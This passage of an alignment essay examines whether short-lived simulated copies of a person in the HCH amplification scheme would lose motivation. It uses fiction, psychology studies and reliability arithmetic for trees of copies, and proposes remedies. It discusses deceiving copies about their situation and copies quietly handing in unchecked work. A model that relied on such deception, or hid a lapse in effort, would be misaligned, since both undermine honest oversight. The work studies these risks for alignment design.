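The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, gives a much bleaker picture of copied workers. It is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a brain scan of the researcher Miguel Acevedo that people have copied and run an enormous number of times. Acevedo volunteered for the original scan but never agreed to most of what followed, and came to regret it deeply.

In the story, most scans of other people wake up disoriented and then panic. MMAcevedo became so popular because it wakes up pleasant and excited, and wants to know which experiment it will take part in. It works best if its operators tell it the year is 2033, which is soon after the scan, because later dates raise awkward questions. If it learns that the original Acevedo has died, it becomes withdrawn and reluctant to cooperate, so the operators usually say he is enjoying his retirement.

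A story isn't evidence about what copies would do, but "Lena" does expose an assumption in the argument from selection, which is that copies selected for their work would be willing workers. A copy may also work because it doesn't know the truth, and an employer who saw only the output couldn't tell the difference. The economy in "Lena" has selected its workers at least as ruthlessly as Hanson's would, and has ended up with a man who is easy to deceive about the date.

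Deception would also prevent the change in priorities that socioemotional selectivity theory predicts, because a copy who expected to go home after the lemma wouldn't think his time was short. Cognition did something comparable when it gave Sonnet 4.5 a context window that looked larger than the part the model could use. But Hugh would probably soon guess that he was a copy. Designers who wanted Hugh's honest judgment on important questions would also be starting every copy with false beliefs. Tricking someone into spending his whole existence on a lemma is also much worse than asking him to.

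### Death or forgetting

Hanson's and qntm's workers differ in what they know and in who had a say in the arrangement, but a copy's own view of its ending may matter just as much. A copy of Hugh might think, "I am Hugh, and I won't remember this quarter of an hour." On that view it has decades ahead of it, and the theory predicts hardly any change in its priorities. It would also be working for itself in a sense, since Hugh gets the answer. Or it might think that it began two minutes ago and will die in 13, which would leave it almost no future. The two copies would be in the same situation and disagree only about what counts as Hugh surviving.

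The first view has some merit. People forget nearly every quarter-hour of their lives, and losing one more changes little about who Hugh is or what he will do. Doctors often use the sedative midazolam for minor procedures, and many patients follow instructions at the time but remember almost nothing later. They don't seem to regard this as a kind of death. But midazolam also relieves anxiety, so these patients are a poor guide to how calm an unsedated person would be.

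Someone who forgets a party still goes home and wakes up the next day. The copy can reasonably object that the man who goes home is somebody else, who is already elsewhere and never saw the lemma. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases for decades, and Hugh may find one view convincing in the designers' office and the other with two minutes left. If his view changed only when the end was close, as young people's preferences did in Hong Kong, asking him in advance would not reveal the problem.

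## Whether a copy lasting minutes or hours would keep working

Forum discussions of HCH are mostly about whether people can divide hard problems into small pieces and whether mistakes build up. None seems to cover whether the copies would lose interest because they have so little time, so the table compares people from the research with a simulated copy of Hugh that knows it is a copy. A system that only predicts Hugh's answers need not believe that it is about to end.

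| | People imagining an ending | People facing a week without music | Women with metastatic cancer | Relay programmers | Copy of Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time left | Months to decades | Decades | Months to years | Decades | Minutes or hours |
| What ends | A life or a home, in imagination | One pleasure, temporarily | A life | A turn at a puzzle | The copy, while Hugh lives on |
| Time to adjust | Minutes | Minutes | Months or years | None needed | Seconds or minutes |
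| Alternatives within reach | Imaginary ones | A familiar or a new song | Family, friends, rest | Anything else they like doing | Thinking, remembering, writing |
| Who benefits | The participant | The participant | The woman and her family | The next player | The copy above and, in the end, Hugh |
| Freedom to choose | Picks from a short list | Picks one of two songs | Sets her own goals, as far as illness allows | Can leave at any time | Can't change the task but can stop trying |

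Everyone in these studies had far more time left than the copy. Doctors expected the women with cancer to live at least six months, which is more than 17,000 times as long as the copy's 15 minutes. The studies don't show whether the effect of a short future keeps growing as the time left shrinks from months to minutes. It might level off, because someone with a day left and someone with an hour left may both just want to call home.

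### From a short life to a bad answer

For a copy's short life to spoil the answer at the top of the tree, five things would have to happen in turn. First, the copy would have to believe that its own future is short, which it might not if it thinks of Hugh's future as its own. Second, that belief would have to change its priorities. The experiments with imagined endings and the results from Hong Kong support this step best, and the copy would start out rested, the condition in which Segerstrom and colleagues found the effect.

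The new priorities would then have to favour something other than the lemma. The evidence for this is weaker, since some older people who imagined a shorter life chose to put their property documents in order, which is dull work that benefits others. Next, the copy would have to act on its new priorities despite having a job to do. The evidence on this is mildly reassuring, because the positivity effect nearly vanished when researchers gave older people a competing task, and the women with cancer did a tedious computer task about as quickly as healthy women did. Finally, the copy would have to accept the poor answer without noticing.

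Suppose a designer thinks the first step is 60% likely, and the later steps are 80%, 50%, 40% and 50% likely, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then just under 5%. These figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. Adding 20 percentage points to each raises it to 24%.

### The case that the copy would lose interest

Hugh normally has several reasons to work on a lemma. Somebody may pay him, his colleagues may think better of him, and he may learn a method he can use again. A copy with 15 minutes gets none of this, and nobody can punish it for stopping. The usual answer is that the main reason remains because somebody else can use the result, as in the slot-machine example. But people usually work for several reasons at once, so a copy that has lost most of them may try less hard, even if the most important one is intact.

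Thoughts of the people Hugh loves would also compete for the copy's attention. Young people who imagine an ending prefer to see a close relative, and the copy could think about Hugh's daughter instead of the lemma without leaving the room. Its answer is its only way of reaching the outside world, so it could submit a farewell letter to her instead of a proof.

However, Hugh's daughter will still see him at dinner, and a farewell from one of his copies would only puzzle her. A dying woman thinks about her family partly because they will have to manage without her. Hugh's family will still have him, so the copy should not feel that it owes them its last minutes, though it might still miss them.

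The lemma may also seem more pointless because it is the copy's last, just as people in Winet's experiment liked a meaningless route less when it was their last walk of the season. People can dislike a job and still do it properly, but the experiment didn't test whether they would if the job took up all the time they had left.

Probably the best argument that a short-lived copy would stop working is that it would be giving up all the time it has. The evidence that people stick to assigned tasks comes from volunteers who got the rest of the day back afterwards, so it may not apply to such a copy. The best reply is that 15 minutes is also too short for most of what a person would rather do, such as visiting someone, travelling or finishing raising a child.

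### The case that the copy would carry on

Holden Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a similar situation from the copy's point of view. Its "digital people" are simulations of particular people, and they live in virtual surroundings. One of them has a deadline at work and orders a temporary copy of himself after only half listening to the company's explanation. The copy wakes up alone in a nice hotel room. On a video call, the original asks it to write the first half of a report that day while he writes the second half.

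The copy protests that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one. The original replies that tomorrow somebody will wake up with the same mind, friends and memories, missing only the memory of this day, and asks how that differs from an ordinary night's sleep. He adds that people they both care about are counting on them. If the copy refuses, it will spend the day in the hotel room, since its world contains little else, and then go to sleep anyway with the deadline missed. If it does the work, it gets dinner with its favourite people at its favourite restaurant. Karnofsky imagines that some people would agree at this point.

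The essay is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how many people would agree. Karnofsky wrote both sides of the conversation to answer readers who thought temporary copies would be treated unfairly. His copy is also much better off than Hugh's, because it gets a whole day, a good dinner and half of a report it already cared about. In HCH, the conversation alone could easily use up five of a copy's 15 minutes.

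Still, the original's arguments are a good starting point. The most important is that the copy doesn't really die. Elsewhere in the essay, a woman called Alice, who has gone digital, fears death because nobody like her would be left in the world, her plans would stay unfinished, and the people who care about her would lose her. None of this happens when a copy of Hugh ends, so if Hugh fears death for the same reasons, his copy has little to fear. But a person can accept this and still not want to stop existing. When the original says that he will carry on living and that he and the copy are the same person, Karnofsky's copy answers, "I still think this might be dying." The original then compares it to sleep, and the copy replies only, "Uhhhh."

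The lack of anything else to do is a weaker reason to expect good work. The copy would have no better task to switch to, but it could still work on the lemma carelessly or just sit and remember things. If Hugh finds the problem interesting, a copy in an empty room might welcome it as a way to avoid thinking about the end.

The copy's starting point gives more reason to expect it to keep working. A moment earlier it was Hugh, who had agreed to take part and presumably wanted the project to succeed, and it keeps his plans and mood. If a person's intentions usually last for a quarter of an hour, the copy may finish the lemma before it has thought much about its situation. Volunteers who imagine a shorter life name different goals within minutes, but people may take longer to drop work they have already started than to change an answer.

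Finally, the copy may care about the question at the top of the tree. It may even realise that if it stops because its lemma is dull, other copies with dull lemmas will probably stop for the same reason, and the whole project will fail. A copy that thinks this way has much more at stake than lemma Aa. But philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own choice as if it settled the choices of others who think alike, and a copy worried about its end may never think about this.

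Hugh's copy seems more likely to keep working if Hugh cares about the project and understood the arrangement before he volunteered. It would be unwise to expect careful work from someone picked at random who learns only after the copying that he is a copy.

### Fifteen minutes and four hours

Some of these problems take up about the same amount of time however long the copy lasts. Suppose a copy needs five minutes to take in the news that it is a copy, and can't concentrate for its last five minutes because the end is so near. It would lose two-thirds of its life if it had 15 minutes, but only about 4% if it had four hours. If people react to an ending only when it is close, as in Hong Kong, the four-hour copy may also have a long calm stretch in the middle.

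Other problems grow with time. Few people get bored or tired in 15 minutes, but many do in four hours. A longer life also improves the alternatives to working. Nobody can do much in 15 minutes alone in a room, but in four hours a person could write down his thoughts about his life or compose a piece of music. The four-hour copy also has time to think the situation through and reasonably decide that it would rather not work.

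So the short-lived copy is more likely to give a hurried or distracted answer, and the longer-lived one is more likely to deliberately stop working. The designers could discourage stopping by promising the copy some free time, like the dinner in Karnofsky's sketch. Half an hour off at the end of four hours takes up an eighth of the copy's time. An eighth of 15 minutes is less than two minutes, which is hardly worth having.

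They could also replace one long session with a relay of short ones, as in the iteration that Ought describes, where each copy also learns how many turns remain. Sixteen copies with 15 minutes each would have the same four hours in total. Each would stay fresh, and all but the last would know that another copy would continue from their notes, which might make it easier to stop without a finished proof. But all 16 would have to take in the news that they were short-lived copies. At five minutes each, that would use up 80 minutes of the four hours, not counting the time spent reading notes.

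### A small effect in a tree of 40

Nearly all the effects in the research are modest, but a modest effect on each copy could still make a whole tree of copies fail. Suppose each question leads to three subquestions, with three levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes, each of which is one person answering one question. Suppose also that the final answer is right only if all 40 people do their work well, and that the nodes fail independently.

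If each copy in a tree of 40 copies does its work well 99% of the time, the chance that all 40 do is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If each does so 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 13%. That drop would occur if only one copy in 25 lost interest, and a psychologist would need a very large experiment to detect a difference that small.

A tree of this size gives the right answer 90% of the time only if each node works well about 99.7% of the time. With one more level, the tree has 121 nodes and gives the right answer only about 30% of the time if each node is 99% reliable. The tree Christiano discussed, with more than a billion people, would almost never give the right answer on these assumptions.

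These assumptions are pessimistic, because many failures do no lasting damage. If a copy sends back a blank page or a note saying that it gave up, the copy above can ask again. Suppose that nodes are 95% reliable, and that the copy above notices four out of five failures and gives each of those questions to a new copy. Only about 1.2% of the questions then end with a bad answer, and the tree works 62% of the time instead of 13%. A copy who writes "I'd rather not do this" causes far less trouble than one who writes a proof he hasn't checked, so the most important factor is whether a copy that has lost interest admits it.

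### Why the copies would lose interest together

Asking a new copy helps only if it behaves differently, and copies of one person often won't. They share Hugh's temperament, his view of what counts as survival and his mood on the day he was copied. If lemma Aa bores one copy into giving up, it will probably bore the next one too. Two perfect simulations that start in the same state and read the same words would do the same thing, unless the simulation includes randomness.

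The consequences depend on why the copies lose interest. The table compares three possibilities, and in each one a node fails 5% of the time on average. In the last column, three copies answer each question, and the tree works if at least two of them do good work at every node.

| Why copies lose interest | Tree works with one copy per question | Tree works with three copies per question |
|---|---|---|
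| By chance, separately for each copy | 13% | 75% |
| Because of the question, so that every copy that gets it does the same | 13% | 13% |
| Because of Hugh, so that either all his copies do or none do | 95% | 95% |

If the trouble lies in Hugh's character, the tree is much more likely to work than the simple calculation suggests. There is a 5% chance that Hugh is the wrong person and everything fails, and a 95% chance that he is the right one. The invented estimate of just under 5% earlier in this section is mostly this kind of risk, because it reflects a designer's ignorance about Hugh more than differences between his copies. But if he is the wrong person, repeating the work doesn't help, because the copies checking it would have lost interest too.

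The middle row is the worst case. If Hugh loses interest in one out of every 20 questions, almost every tree will contain at least one such question, and asking three copies or a thousand gets the same poor answer. Questions at the bottom of a tree are the smallest and most routine, so most of the dull ones are probably there. The copy one level up could reword the question, or the designers could keep several versions of Hugh, saved on different days. Either might turn some of these failures into random ones, which asking more copies can fix.

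Shared failures are at least easier to discover in advance. If every copy of Hugh would stop working, the designers can find out by running two or three of them. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance of stopping, they would need to run about 60 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one stop.

### Stating the purpose of each subquestion

The simplest remedy is to tell each copy what its answer is for. The copy above it would have to write this, perhaps in a sentence explaining that lemma Aa is needed for lemma A, which will help settle a conjecture that Hugh cares about. Judging by the experiment on labelling medical images, this should stop a copy from growing careless because it thinks nobody will use its answer, but it probably won't make the copy more accurate than it would otherwise be.

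Explaining also takes time. A copy with 15 minutes that spends one minute explaining the purpose of each of its three subquestions has used a fifth of its life. Longer explanations would defeat the aim of dividing the problem into pieces that make sense on their own. An honest explanation may also be discouraging. Some subquestions are minor, and a copy could reasonably care less after reading that its lemma is one of three possible routes to a result that may not matter. A one-sentence explanation takes little enough time to be worth including, but it is unlikely to solve the motivation problem by itself.

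### Choosing suitable people

Choosing the right person should help much more, because all the copies would share whatever made him suitable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that people may vary significantly in how well they answer questions, and calls for experiments on the human side of AI alignment, including on emotion and bias. Willingness to work as a short-lived copy probably varies at least as much. Good candidates might enjoy mathematics for its own sake, think of the original as their continuation, and stay hopeful when time is limited, as the more authentic people did in the experiments by Davis and Hicks.

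Hanson expects competition to find such people, but HCH's designers would need someone with good judgment as well as productivity. If one person in 20 has the judgment they want, one in 20 has the right temperament, and the two are unrelated, only one person in 400 has both. But the two may be related. Someone who feels nothing about his own ending might have unusual views about other people's lives, which would be a serious drawback if the question at the top of the tree were about economic policy.

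Candidates should also think carefully about the arrangement before agreeing to it. The copy in Karnofsky's essay is upset partly because his original hardly listened to the explanation, and Karnofsky suggests that the company could require consultations first. A candidate could rehearse the moment of waking up as a copy until he was used to it. That wouldn't prove he would stay calm, but it should shorten the five minutes of shock for every copy.

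Using several people in one tree would protect it against a flaw in any one of them. If Hugh and four others each answered every question and Hugh alone lost interest, this would affect only one answer in five. With several people, the tree would no longer give Hugh's enlightened judgment, but it might give something just as useful.

### Giving copies a future

A simulated copy can be given a long future. When Karnofsky's copy keeps refusing, the original offers it retirement. It can go on living on a computer that runs it very slowly and cheaply, among other retired copies that include most of the people important to it. Socioemotional selectivity theory would predict no shift in the priorities of a copy that expects to live for decades. This remedy also avoids the lies told in "Lena".

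Keeping retired copies running would be practical for a tree of 40, but hardly for a tree of a billion. Even at a thousandth of normal speed, a billion retired copies would use as much computing power as a million people at full speed.

The original's sequence of offers would also give any copy who knew the script good reason to refuse at first. A copy that agrees at once gets a dinner and then ends, while one that holds out gets to retire. If it still refuses, it can stay at normal speed, like an identical twin, but neither the copy nor the original may make temporary copies again. Designers who planned to offer retirement would do better to promise it to every copy from the beginning.

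### Imitating ordinary working sessions

The most direct remedy is to train a system on records of Hugh answering subquestions on ordinary working days, much as Christiano and colleagues proposed, and not simulate anyone. This removes the first of the five steps, because the records would not reflect a belief that the end is near.

The records would have to cover the kinds of question that come up deep in a tree, including tiny and repetitive ones. If they contained only interesting problems, the system would have to guess how Hugh would respond to dull ones. The questions also shouldn't mention copies or their lifespans.

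Hugh will sometimes be bored or in a hurry to get to lunch, and a faithful predictor will learn this too. If he does careless work in 5% of his sessions, the system may give careless answers about 5% of the time. At that rate, a tree of 40 answers has only about a 13% chance of containing no careless ones. The designers could pay Hugh to check his work and leave out the sessions in which he didn't. Some of the remaining lapses would depend on his day rather than the question. The system would reproduce those more or less at random, so asking it the same question three times and comparing the answers would catch many of them.
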